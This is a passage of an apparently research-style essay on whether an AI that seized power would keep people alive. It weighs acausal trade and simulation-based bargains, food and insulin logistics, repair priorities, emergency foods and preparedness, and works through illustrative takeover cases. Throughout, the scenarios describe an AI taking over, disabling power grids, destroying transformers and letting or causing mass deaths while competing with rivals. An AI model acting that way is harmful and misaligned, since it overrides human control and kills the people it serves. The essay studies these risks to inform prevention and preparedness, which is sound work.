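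Matolcsi replies that the offers are unlikely to be so evenly matched. Anyone who simulates Earth at the moment when humans build powerful AI probably has a connection to Earth. The most likely simulators are the descendants of humans who kept control and the AIs that defeated humans in other worlds. Matolcsi thinks the descendants would have at least as much reason as the AIs to run such simulations, but accepts that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it stopped trying to please any of them.

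Soares's most technical doubt is about how many human civilisations succeed. If success from here would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only about one branch of reality in 4 × 10²² would have humans with resources to offer the others. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, the reachable universe contains roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars. Even if the successful humans gave away everything they had, they could offer each of the other branches only about a twentieth of a star. That is much more matter than Earth contains, but far less than the quarter of a galaxy that an AI would lose by delaying for a month.

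Matolcsi considers those odds much too pessimistic, and also argues that those who reward the AI for sparing people don't have to share humanity's history up to the present day. They could come from a branch of history that split from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have thought of the same plan. Many more of those might succeed.

The successful humans might also prefer to use their wealth for something else. Soares guesses that one large flourishing civilisation is worth more than two small ones, so they would rather keep their planets. Matolcsi answers that not everyone would have to agree. A small minority who wanted to save people in other worlds could provide all the resources needed if they were free to use their own share of the galaxies, and Matolcsi promises to be one of them.

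The AI would also have to take the offer seriously. Matolcsi admits that it might dismiss the idea of unseen simulators, as many shrewd people do, or look for flaws in the world around it and conclude that this world was real. Matolcsi thinks the AI could never be sure of that, because it would not know how much computing power existed outside its world, and simulators could alter its senses or even its thoughts.

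Direct care for humans seems a more dependable motive than the prospect of a reward for preserving them, since it doesn't require the AI to believe in anyone it can't see. A reward could still matter to an AI that didn't care about humans. It might matter most to an AI that wanted only to survive, because it would give up very little by cooperating.

### Saving humanity without saving most people

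An AI could preserve the human species while nearly everyone alive today died. A settlement of 10,000 people might be enough for humanity to continue, but it would include only about one in every 830,000 people now living. Such a settlement might satisfy an alien buyer who wanted living humans, or an AI that wanted the species to survive.

Greenblatt lists ways to preserve people that use fewer and fewer of the AI's resources. Keeping Earth in good condition would probably take less than a billionth of them. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled would take even less. Scanning their brains and running the copies on computers might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt counts a scan as a death if the person would not accept it after thinking it over, and many people would not. The AI would also have to reach people before they died, or soon enough afterwards that their brains had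 not decayed.

The motives differ in how many of today's people they would protect.

| Motive | The least that might satisfy it | What would give the AI a reason to save everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Care for humans | A small population, or an altered version of humanity | Care for the people who are alive now |
| Trade with aliens | A few people, or stored brain scans | Buyers who pay for each survivor |
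| Acausal trade | Whatever the AI predicts that its partners want | Partners who value each life |
| Simulation argument | Any lasting population, or running copies of people's brains | A reward that falls with every death |

Matolcsi's payments fall with each death until only a fifth of humanity is left. With 8.3 billion people alive, the AI loses one planet for every 830 million it kills, so it receives 5 planets if half of humanity survives and 2 if a fifth does. It also receives 2 for any smaller population that lasts. An AI that had already killed four fifths of humanity would therefore gain nothing by saving more of the rest than a lasting population needs.

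Matolcsi would deduct planets from the AI's reward for people it kills, but doesn't say whether that includes someone who starves after the AI disables a power grid. The AI is also required to stabilise the world, which suggests that a good AI should restore supplies, but an AI trying to guess what its simulators wanted could read the terms more narrowly. If the people offering the reward cared about indirect deaths, they would do better to base it on how many people were still alive a few years later.

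Soares gives another reason an AI's care might not help people who already exist. Humans who want to protect nature might also want to change it, for instance so that wild animals no longer suffer. An AI with a slight fondness for humans might similarly replace them with something it liked better. The motive readers of Soares's post described, respect for beings that are already present, would avoid this problem because it applies to particular people rather than to humanity in general.

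The two aims differ even more clearly in timing. An AI that wanted the species to continue could wait until most people had starved and then feed the survivors, while one that wanted to save each person would have to act sooner, for example by getting insulin to a town before its patients ran out.

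## What keeping billions of people fed would require

Feeding everyone would mean delivering about 5 million tonnes of grain, or other food with the same calories, every day. The world's trucks, trains and ships already carry many times that weight. An AI that took over a working economy could therefore keep most people fed by letting food workers keep their electricity, fuel and pay. If the economy had already collapsed, the AI would have to restart or replace it.

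### The daily delivery

At 2,100 kcal each, 8.3 billion people need about 17.4 trillion kcal a day. In grain, that is:

- 17.4 trillion kcal ÷ 3,500 kcal per kg ≈ 5 billion kg, or 5 million tonnes
- 5 million tonnes ÷ 25 tonnes per truck ≈ 200,000 truckloads

Each person's share is 600 grams.

The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, distributed 2.3 million tonnes of food in 2025, according to its *Annual Performance Report for 2025*. That would feed the world for about 11 hours. The 4.8 million tonnes it distributed in 2022 would have lasted just under a day.

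US trucks carried 11.47 billion tons of freight in 2025, according to Factor Automotor's *Transporte carretero en EE. UU. ingresó 936 mil 400 mdd en 2025*. That is about 28 million metric tonnes a day, nearly six times the weight of a daily grain ration for everyone on Earth.

The table gives a rough estimate of what the deliveries would take. It assumes each truck drives 170 miles full and comes back empty. This 340-mile round trip is about a day's work for a US truck, which averaged 85,991 miles over 250 days in 2025, according to Truck News' *Cost to operate a truck hit record $2.34 per mile in 2025* (2026). The other assumptions are round numbers.

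| Need | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks and drivers | One load per working day, 250 working days a year | 290,000 of each |
| Diesel | 200 litres per load | 40 million litres a day |
| Electricity to mill the grain | 100 kilowatt-hours per tonne | 0.5 terawatt-hours a day |
| Electricity for drinking water | 50 litres per person, 1 kilowatt-hour per 1,000 litres | 0.4 terawatt-hours a day |
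| People handing out food | One for every 500 people fed | 17 million |

The United States alone has 3.45 million professional truck drivers, about twelve times as many as the deliveries would need. The trucks would burn about 12 million tonnes of diesel a year, roughly a ninth of what the world's farms use. Milling and drinking water would take about 1% of the world's electricity. Cooking would take about 5%, at half a kilowatt-hour per person per day, although many people could burn gas or wood instead.

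Running a truck in the United States cost $2.336 a mile in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute's *New ATRI Report Details Accelerating Costs and Low Profitability Despite Cuts* (2026). At that rate, the trucking would cost about $58 billion a year, or $7 per person. Grain at an assumed $250 a tonne would add $55 per person.

Food aid costs more than this. WFP is asking for $12 billion to help 91 million people in 2027, according to Reuters' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026). That is $132 per person, which is higher partly because WFP works in war zones and pays for more than food. Helping everyone in the world at the same cost per person would take $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 1% of the world's economic output.

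These estimates overstate how much trucking would be needed, because hundreds of millions of people live beside the fields where their food grows. But they leave out shipping between continents, and people can't stay healthy on grain alone. Only 13% of the food rations the World Food Programme distributed in 2025 met its nutrition standards.

They also leave out growing the food, which is most of the work. According to FAO, 916 million people worked in farming, forestry and fishing in 2023. Adding people who process, transport and sell food brings the total to nearly 1.3 billion, about two in five workers.

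Medicines weigh very little compared with food. If each of the 9.5 million people with type 1 diabetes injects 40 units of insulin a day, they use about 1,400 tonnes of liquid a year, which would fit in 56 trucks without packaging. The difficulty is keeping the insulin cool and getting it to each person.

### Three ways to keep supplies coming

An AI could leave people and firms at their jobs, give workers their orders itself, or replace them with machines.

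To leave people at their jobs, the AI would have to keep power, phones and banks running and honour existing wages and debts. A baker would go on ordering flour because customers were still paying for bread, and nobody would have to plan the work of 1.3 billion people. This would fail if workers were too frightened to come in, or if the AI's own factories took the diesel and gas that farms need. People who lost their income could also go hungry even if the shops were full. A regular payment to everyone would prevent much of that hunger as long as there was enough food to buy.

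If the banks had failed but the trucks and roads were intact, an AI could direct food distribution itself. It would tell one crew which silo to empty and another where to take the grain, much as delivery apps already direct drivers. It would need working phones, accurate counts of food and fuel, and some way to reward or compel workers.

A planner with bad information can cause a famine. In China between 1959 and 1961, local officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died. An AI could check fields by satellite, but farmers who feared it might still hide grain.

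The record of the World Food Programme (WFP) suggests what central direction can achieve on a small scale. In 2025, its first deliveries arrived an average of 48 hours after an emergency began. However, WFP reached only a quarter of the people facing acute hunger in the countries where it worked, because it lacked money and because fighting and officials blocked its staff. An AI that controlled the world might not face those obstacles, but it would lack the suppliers WFP relies on if the rest of the economy had stopped.

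Replacing people with machines would protect deliveries from strikes, fear and sabotage, but it would need far more robots than exist. Factories worldwide had roughly 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, about one for every 280 people who work in food, and most of them can't work outside a factory.

What machines can do depends on how predictable the work is:

- In farming, tractors can steer themselves across large flat fields, drones spray crops and robots milk cows. People still do most of the work on small or steep plots, pick most soft fruit and mend broken machinery.
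- In freight, driverless trucks and warehouse robots are already at work, but people still do much of the loading, most city deliveries and nearly all the maintenance.
- In grid repair, drones inspect power lines and crews use robotic arms to handle live wires. Replacing a large transformer still takes a skilled crew, a crane and a special vehicle.

Better AI could make existing machines more useful, but many more would still have to be built. If one robot could do the work of ten people and cost $20,000, replacing the food workforce would take 130 million robots and $2.6 trillion. The factories making them would compete with the AI's other projects for electricity, metals and chips. An AI could reduce the number of robots needed by merging small farms into large ones, as rich countries have done, but that would also take years.

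Leaving people at their jobs would require by far the least new equipment and planning, but probably the most electricity and fuel. People who buy food earn their wages in offices, shops and factories, which need power too, so the AI would have to leave people much more than the 1% of electricity that goes into milling and water. Soon after a takeover, an AI might have too few computers and factories to use all that electricity, so it would lose little by leaving it to people. Once it could use the output of every power station, feeding people a bare ration grown by machines might take fewer resources than keeping them at their jobs.

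People with phones, fuel and money can organise against an AI, so one that was still fighting might prefer to control supplies directly, even if that fed fewer people.

### Which repairs would save the most lives

If services had already failed, the AI would have to decide what to restore first. The best order depends on how many people each repair would save, how soon they would die without it, and how long the repair takes. Hospital patients would die first, but hunger would eventually kill far more people, and restarting the food supply takes weeks. Work on both would therefore have to begin almost at once, in roughly this order:

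1. Take diesel and oxygen to hospitals, and diesel and water to dialysis clinics.
2. Restore phones, grid control rooms and the power stations that can start without outside electricity.
3. Power the waterworks and sewage pumps, and deliver chlorine.
4. Restart refineries and fuel depots, then silos, mills and food trucks.
5. Restart the factories that make insulin and other essential drugs before pharmacies and patients use up their stocks.
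6. Restart fertiliser plants and get diesel to farms before the next planting or harvest.
7. Reconnect the remaining homes, beginning where heat or cold is most dangerous.

The season could change this order. If crops were ready to harvest, diesel for combine harvesters would move close to the top.

When choosing what to repair first, how long each repair takes matters as much as how soon people would die without it. Suppose one crew has to repair both a waterworks serving 500,000 people, which takes 5 days, and a refinery that fuels food trucks for 5 million people, which takes 40 days. Dirty water would start killing people within a week or two, and starvation would kill large numbers from about day 60. If the crew repaired the waterworks first, the water would return on day 5 and the fuel on day 45, both in time for most people. If it repaired the refinery first, 500,000 people would have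 no running water until day 45.

But if the refinery needed 58 days of work, repairing the waterworks first would delay the fuel until day 63. The crew would probably save more lives by starting on the refinery while others took bleach and tankers of water to the town.

### Competition for power, fuel and transformers

Meeting basic needs takes little electricity compared with running large data centres. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, enough to mill a day's grain for about 400 million people. Pausing about 40 data centres of that size would free enough electricity for all the milling and drinking water in the table, if power lines could carry it to where it was needed.

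Diesel could also go either to data centres or to food deliveries. A 100-megawatt data centre with two days of diesel for its backup generators would hold about 1.3 million litres. Trucks could use that fuel to deliver 6,500 loads of food, which together would provide a day's ration for 270 million people.

Electricity and diesel are easy to divide. An AI could power homes for four hours a day, long enough for people to charge phones, cook and fill water tanks, and use the electricity for its computers the rest of the time. But it couldn't split a transformer between a chip factory and a distant city. If it put every new transformer into its own power stations for a year, a region could remain without power even while the world generated more electricity than before.

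Some factories should get power before homes even if saving lives is the only aim. A transformer factory without electricity can't make the equipment that would reconnect the homes, and a fertiliser plant that stays shut reduces the next harvest. But an AI could make the same argument for a robot factory or a data centre that plans food deliveries, and people without power would have no easy way to check whether the argument was true.

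### Emergency foods

If deliveries resumed but harvests had shrunk, people would need other food. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options for a worldwide loss of infrastructure and for a loss of sunlight, such as a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun for years. Several of these foods need working industry, so they suit a loss of sunlight much better than a loss of infrastructure.

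| Food | How soon | How much it could supply | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops now used for animal feed and fuel | Days to weeks | About 70% more food calories than people get from crops now | Trucks, and fewer farm animals |
| Crops relocated to other regions | At least one growing season | Hundreds of millions of people in a severe nuclear winter | Seed, training and transport |
| Seaweed | Under a year | Up to 45% of the world's calorie needs | Rope, boats and drying |
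| Crops in simple greenhouses | After the first year | About 30% of the world's food needs | Plastic film and timber |
| Sugar made from wood | About six months to begin | About half of US calorie needs | Working paper mills and breweries |
| Bacteria fed on natural gas | About two to four years | All US calorie needs | Gas, electricity and over 700 new factories |

Redirecting crops to people would help soonest. The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 could have fed about 600 million people. García Martínez and colleagues suggest changing biofuel laws so that fuel companies can stop buying crops in a food crisis. This would provide a food reserve without the need for storage. They also recommend cutting back animal breeding immediately, because slaughterhouses could not easily process animals faster. They cite an estimate that tripling food prices would reduce waste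 after harvest from 24–29% to 6–10%, though many poor people could not afford food at those prices.

Moving crops to new regions mainly helps when the climate cools. After a nuclear winter, farmers nearer the equator could grow potatoes, wheat and rapeseed that had failed further north. If industry collapsed but the weather stayed normal, there would be less reason to move crops, and farmers might gain more by planting some rapeseed and turning its oil into tractor fuel.

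Seaweed grows on ropes hung from buoys, and people farmed it long before they had electricity. The 45% estimate is for a nuclear winter and depends on making rope very quickly. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people can eat only limited amounts of it untreated, so some would have to be fed to animals.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) is the most detailed study of industrial foods. It models a scenario in which all crops die at once and never grow again, power stations, roads and factories are undamaged, and the United States has to feed itself without trade. If the disaster struck in September, just before the main harvest, stored food and slaughtered livestock would last 21 to 22 months with strict rationing. Crops stored in December would last almost 70 months.

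Richards concludes that the best replacement would be bacteria grown in steel tanks on methane, the main component of natural gas. Companies already sell dried bacteria of this kind as animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16% of its natural gas production and 6% of its electricity. The factories would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9% of a year's economic output.

Building enough food factories in time would be very difficult. A factory making 100,000 tonnes a year would normally take 42 to 50 months to build and start up. Richards estimates that this could fall to 22 to 29 months with no permits to wait for and crews working around the clock. Even on the fastest schedule, the factories would be finished at about the time the food ran out, and only if the country could build hundreds of them at once. Existing paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants could provide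 perhaps another three months of food by making sugar from wood.

After a takeover, these foods would help most if the AI kept industry running but ruined farmland or blocked sunlight. They would help little in the first year of a blackout, because a country that could build and power 700 food factories could usually feed more people by fuelling its tractors and trucks.

### What people could prepare beforehand

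A 90-day food reserve would require 54 kilograms of grain per person, costing about $14 at $250 a tonne. The whole world would need 450 million tonnes, costing $112 billion plus storage. Governments would have to build up the reserve over several years, since buying it all at once would raise prices and cause hunger. Grain kept in homes and villages would be more useful than the same amount in a distant silo, because people could eat it without waiting for a truck.

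Medicine reserves could be much smaller. If patients kept two or three months of insulin, as Boulton and colleagues recommend, and used the oldest first, little would go to waste. Dialysis clinics could agree in advance how to ration sessions and where to send patients, since sharing patients worked well after Hurricane Sandy.

The main expense of manual controls is staff time. Waterworks and food warehouses could practise working by hand once or twice a year, the way Ukraine's grid crews worked after a cyberattack in 2015. A warehouse could also print its stock list every day.

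Spare transformers are expensive, and most fit only a few places. One answer is a standard design that crews can move by road. In a 2012 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, crews took one from St Louis to Houston, assembled it and connected it in less than a week. At an assumed $10 million each, 100 spares would cost $1 billion. They could restore power to many hospitals, waterworks and refineries, but could not replace a whole country's losses.

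Small generators could keep some services going until then. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, describes Williams and colleagues' study of cars modified to run on gas from heated wood. The cars' engines could generate electricity for critical services when fuel deliveries stop.

Preparing to make industrial foods would cost more but could save months in an emergency. Richards estimates that one factory for gas-fed bacteria would cost about $750 million, and that experience from earlier factories would cut emergency construction from about 29 months to 22. Without that experience, a country with 22 months of food could run out seven months before new factories were ready, and people could starve.

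Governments could also plan for doing without industry. García Martínez and colleagues propose a "reverse roadmap" for temporarily returning to simpler farming, water and energy systems. They suggest learning from Cuba, where farmers trained large numbers of oxen to replace tractors after the country lost its Soviet oil in the 1990s. But Cuba could still import some food and fuel, and it had years to adjust.

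In 2026 Gruetzemacher proposed preparing society for emergency shutdowns aimed at a rogue AI. The priorities are food, medicines and backup power. Food may be the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no government has acted on that research. The proposal includes no cost estimates.

Gruetzemacher expects two benefits besides the lives saved directly. Leaders would be more willing to cut off networks or power if they knew that people could live through it, and an AI that expected a shutdown might be less likely to attempt a takeover. But leaders who thought a shutdown was safe might also order one after a false alarm. Stocks that last three months would not protect people if officials needed six months to find every copy of the AI.

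Most of these preparations would be useful even if no AI attempted a takeover. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez et al., 2025) lists AI as one possible cause of a sudden worldwide food crisis, alongside wars, volcanoes and pandemics. It cites forecasts that put the chance of a nuclear war this century above 10%, and gives the same figure for an eruption large enough to change the climate. A reserve of grain, insulin or transformers would help in several of these disasters, so the risk of an AI takeover doesn't have to justify its cost alone.

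## Whether help would come in time

An AI that wanted people to live could still reach them too late. If help took two months to arrive, most people who had run out of food would still be alive, but nearly everyone who depended on dialysis would have died weeks earlier.

### Four delays

Four delays add up to the restoration time after a takeover, counted from the day services stop:

1. until the AI has a preservation motive that it acts on
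2. until it is secure enough to spend effort on people
3. until it can direct the equipment and workers it needs
4. until supplies arrive

An AI could start helping before its takeover was complete, by planning food deliveries while it was still fighting or repairing the grid in regions it already held. If it had cared about people all along, it would not need time to develop a motive to help.

An AI that wanted to preserve people might still not rescue them. Wardens of a nature reserve may value wild deer but let them starve in a hard winter because they don't want to interfere. An AI that valued people in this way would not kill them, but it might not restore their electricity.

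It is hard to predict how long an AI would take to become secure, because a war can last days or years. The AI might help some people before it had won. Greenblatt suggests in notes for Redwood Research that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. That would give it a reason to feed its allies, but not the people on the other side.

Greenblatt has also sketched how an AI could save people from industrial expansion. The AI would build factories at full speed until it could make enough shelters, then move people into them, pausing wherever pollution or heat would kill people before they could be moved. But if the grid had failed during the takeover, people would need food long before they needed the shelters.

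How soon the AI could direct the work depends partly on how much it still relied on people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses an argument by Blake Richards and colleagues that an AI would depend on people until the whole economy was automated. An AI that relied on grid crews would probably be directing them already, and one with a fully automated economy could send robots. The delay could be longest for an AI between these stages. It would no longer need most workers but would have too few robots to replace them, so it would have to persuade frightened people to go back to work.

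Supplies could arrive within days if the grid was intact, but parts of a grid that had lost its large transformers might have no power for more than a year. The table shows roughly how long different people could wait.

| Who needs help | How long they could wait |
|---|---|
| People who can't breathe without a ventilator | Minutes to hours |
| Dialysis patients whose clinic has supplies for three days | About nine days |
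| People with type 1 diabetes and two or three weeks of insulin | About two to six weeks |
| People with two weeks of food at home and no other source | About 74 days |
| Most people who take tablets for HIV or high blood pressure | Months or years |

A day's delay would lead to many more deaths at some times than at others. In the earlier example of a country of 100 million people without services, thousands of people die each day for two months. Six million then starve over about a month, or 200,000 a day.

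### The prediction problem

Acausal trade might not give an AI a motive to spare people early enough. In a comment on Matolcsi's proposal, Greenblatt pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people during a takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations would do. The trade can fail without good predictions.

Suppose an AI would spare people if it thought there was at least a 20% chance that a distant civilisation would give it planets in return. If it can't tell which civilisations would do so, it might put the chance at 60% for all of them. Any one civilisation could then keep its planets, and the AI would still spare people. Once the AI realised this, it would lower its estimate, perhaps to below 20%, and spare nobody. The trade works only if the AI's estimate is at least 20% for a civilisation that would hand over the planets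 and below 20% for one that would not.

A civilisation with many galaxies could study a young AI in great detail, perhaps by simulating it, while the AI would have to predict minds far more advanced than its own.

As the AI grew, it would get better at predicting whether anyone would pay for survivors, but this could come too late for people whose services had failed. If it learned in its second year that someone would have paid for every survivor, it could earn nothing for those who had starved in the third month. An AI that cared directly about people would not need to predict a payment before helping them.

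### Committing before the AI knows more

Matolcsi's proposal, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, would make the AI's prediction easier. The AI would only have to judge whether it might be in a simulation and what the people running one would probably reward, rather than how a particular civilisation would respond to it. Matolcsi compares this to what an AI does in training, when it learns which answers people will approve of.

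Under the proposal, the AI must change its own code to protect people before it can tell whether it is in a simulation, because an AI that already knew its world was real would expect no reward for doing so. A commitment made while it was unsure would still prevent it from choosing to harm people after it found out. Matolcsi expects the AI to become more confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, since few simulators would bother to create so large a world.

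To earn the reward, the AI would have to put off anything that might settle the question early, including building much more intelligent successors, starting large-scale space travel and running calculations meant to strain the simulators' computers.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the two sides have to agree before they have had time to reflect. Two neighbours might agree to share the cost of a fire while neither knows whose house will burn, but after the fire the one whose house survived would have no reason to sign.

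Matolcsi's condition would do less for people whose services had failed. The AI might find it technically hard to change its own goals reliably, and Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed. It would commit never to harm people and to intervene only as much as necessary to stop them from destroying themselves with new technology. An AI that had disabled a power grid could make that commitment and keep its literal terms while millions starved. To prevent those deaths, the commitment would need to include a duty to restore supplies and a deadline.

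Some readers of the proposal thought the simulations were unnecessary, because an AI that reasoned well would care about how much it was offered in total, not how many copies of it the simulators ran. Matolcsi replied that the first AI to take over might not reason that well, and that the possibility of being in a simulation could persuade even an AI with no interest in acausal trade. This reply is relevant to the first weeks of a takeover, when an AI might not have worked out a theory of such trades, though an AI in a hurry might not think about simulations either.

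Greenblatt suggests that a well-specified binding commitment from humanity could also work. It would require humans who kept control to reward AIs that had spared people in other worlds, so a young AI would not have to guess whether those humans would change their minds. But humans who had lost control could not reward any AI, so a promise made in this world could save people only in other worlds. People here would depend on similar promises made by humans or aliens elsewhere.

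It is also unclear how people today could bind their descendants. One reader compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult would probably honour such a vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. The reader answered that future people might have a good use for all their resources, so even that fraction could matter.

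Another reader thought an AI would accept the deal even if it believed the promise had only a 50% chance of being kept. A 50% chance of getting Matolcsi's 10 planets is worth five planets on average, which is more than the one the AI would give up. But this reasoning holds only if sparing people means giving up about one planet, and during a war the AI might have to give up far more.

Greenblatt is more hopeful about AIs that take power gradually, and thinks they could plausibly carry out acausal trade before their industrial expansion killed anyone. Greenblatt's example is one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025. In that ending, AIs become far more capable than people well before they kill everyone, so they would have had time to consider a trade. Greenblatt calls the question "messier" if the best way to take over involves killing people. The same is true if it involves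 cutting off their electricity.

### The argument for waiting

An AI that didn't know whether people would be valuable to it might keep them alive until it knew more. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a letter to future AIs. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter in *Epistle to the Successor*, telling the AI that it will learn much more than it knows now and might discover a reason to want humans. The AI could perhaps recreate humans later, but that might take more resources than preserving them, and the recreated humans would be less inclined to trust it.

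This is a good argument against deliberate killing, because waiting costs so little. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that within a month it will discover a reason to value humanity at one hundred-millionth of its resources. Keeping people alive until then is worth

0.01 × 1/100,000,000 = 1 part in 10 billion

A month's delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion, so waiting is worth six times what it costs.

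If services have failed, the AI can no longer put off deciding whether to keep people alive, because people die while it waits. Keeping them alive requires trucks, diesel and repair crews that it may want for something else.

The argument also gives the AI little reason to help quickly. If it only wanted to be able to study humans or trade them later, it would lose very little by waiting a year, because about 80% of people in the example country would still be alive then.

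An AI might also store scans of people's brains instead of keeping them alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that a young AI might prefer this because it would not know which aliens or trading partners existed, or what they would pay for. It could sell the scans to the widest range of buyers or use them to rebuild people later. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive would not take many more resources, and expected that those willing to pay would mostly want to respect people's own preferences.

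Chakrabarti asks any AI determined to replace humanity to first make sure it can restore the Earth. That might prevent a rash decision, but an AI confident it could recreate people would have less reason to rush food to a starving city. A reader of the 2023 letter worried instead that such arguments might persuade an AI to keep people alive without making sure their lives were worth living.

### Rivalry and patience

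Even a patient AI might be unwilling to wait if it had a rival. Christiano argues that a delay of a few days hardly changes what a society can gain in the long run, but in a conflict between AIs, it could decide which of them gets most of the resources.

In the earlier example of two equal AIs that double their industry every month, if one paused for even three days to help people, its share would fall from 50% to about 48%, which is more than 3% below what it would have had. Both would lose almost nothing by agreeing to let food convoys through, provided each could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

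Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that competition between AIs could protect people. In the model, an AI too strong for any government to punish controls one area, and equally strong rivals control others. The AI wants what people produce. People stay if it takes only part of this, but if it takes everything, they move what they can to a rival's area and the first AI's later income falls.

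Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, T what it gets in each period by taking part, and s the smaller amount it gets in each period after people leave. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values income in the next period compared with income now. Taking part is the better choice if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI would leave people enough to live on only if its δ were at least two thirds. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would do so. But if a war gave it only an even chance of surviving until the next period, future income would be worth half as much to it, so its δ would in effect fall to 0.45 and it would take everything.

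Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson thinks an AI would usually be patient because it has no natural lifespan. That seems reasonable for an AI that has already won, but one that might soon lose has less reason to plan far ahead. During a blackout, people without fuel might also be unable to leave. In the model, people are protected only while they produce something the AI wants, which would exclude many of the old and the sick.

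AIs that are impatient by nature may be less dangerous. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared little about the future would care less about taking over, especially if a takeover took a long time, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. But this would not apply to a patient AI that was hurrying only because it had a rival.

Chakrabarti's letter gives a reason for an AI with rivals to treat people well. A hidden AI that shares human values might exist, and harming large numbers of people could start a war with it. An AI that took this possibility seriously might keep hospitals supplied even before its own position was secure, or it might decide to strike first.

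### Three illustrative cases

The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts, and the numbers of days are invented. Each case uses the example country of 100 million people and assumes that the AI wanted from the beginning to preserve people.

| Case | Motive | Security | Control of equipment and labour | Arrival of supplies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gains control with services running | 0 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
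| Contested takeover, large equipment intact | 0 days | 21 | 7 | 12 | 40 |
| Large equipment destroyed: emergency food | 0 days | 30 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Large equipment destroyed: grid power | 0 days | 30 | 15 | 320 | 365 |

If the AI gained control while services were running, everyone could be saved, including people on ventilators. The AI would only have to leave supplies alone or replace whatever it took. The danger would come later, when it wanted the power stations and the land for itself. By then it would have time to build shelters, and it might be able to predict distant civilisations well enough to trade with them, which could give it a motive to keep people alive. That motive would be enough if it led the AI to devote a billionth of its resources to them. But if frightened workers stayed at home or a government cut the power, the takeover could become contested.

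In the contested takeover, services return after 40 days. Under assumptions similar to those in the earlier example, around 300,000 people die before then, including nearly everyone who depended on a ventilator or dialysis and more than half of the people with type 1 diabetes. Hardly anyone has starved by that point, and the six million people with no food can still be saved.

In this case, the AI might need a much stronger motive to save people during the three weeks of fighting than after it. To save patients who would die in those weeks, it might have to value them at more than 1% of everything it could ever have, as in the earlier example of sparing the power lines to hospitals. Once it had won, being willing to give up a billionth of its resources could be enough to save the people with no food. Even if it only began to want to help three weeks after winning, it could get food to them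 by about day 61, before most of them died.

When large equipment has been destroyed, people need help before the grid can be repaired. Food arriving on day 65 could prevent most of the 18 million deaths from hunger in the earlier one-year example. Without electricity, clean water or medicine, about 2.3 million people could still die during the year. Sending bleach and medicines with the food would reduce that number.

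Feeding the 60 million people who depend on trucks would take 36,000 tonnes of grain a day, or about 1,440 truckloads. At 200 litres a load, the trucks would use 288,000 litres of diesel a day. The backup fuel of one 100-megawatt data centre would run them for four and a half days. Sustaining this for a year would be harder, because the AI would have to run refineries on generators and get diesel to farms in time for planting and harvest.

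The country's 115,000 people with type 1 diabetes would need only about 46 litres of insulin a day. But without it, most would die before day 65, so it would have to arrive much sooner than the food. In a worldwide failure, the AI would also have to find surviving stocks or restart an insulin factory, using generators to power it, within the first few weeks.

A weak motive to help could be enough here too if the AI had no rival, even if feeding people for a year set its own industry back by a year. But against an equal rival, pausing for just one month would cut the AI's share of everything within reach from a half to a third, so it would have to value the people it saved at about a sixth of that total.

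An AI that had destroyed a country's transformers to win would probably have been fairly weak compared with its opponents, and perhaps also poor at prediction. It would be less likely to help in the hope of a distant reward, so people's survival would depend more on whether it cared about them directly. It would also have to act quickly. A further two-week delay at any stage would push the first food deliveries to day 79, when people who had run out of food on day 14 would already be dying in large numbers.
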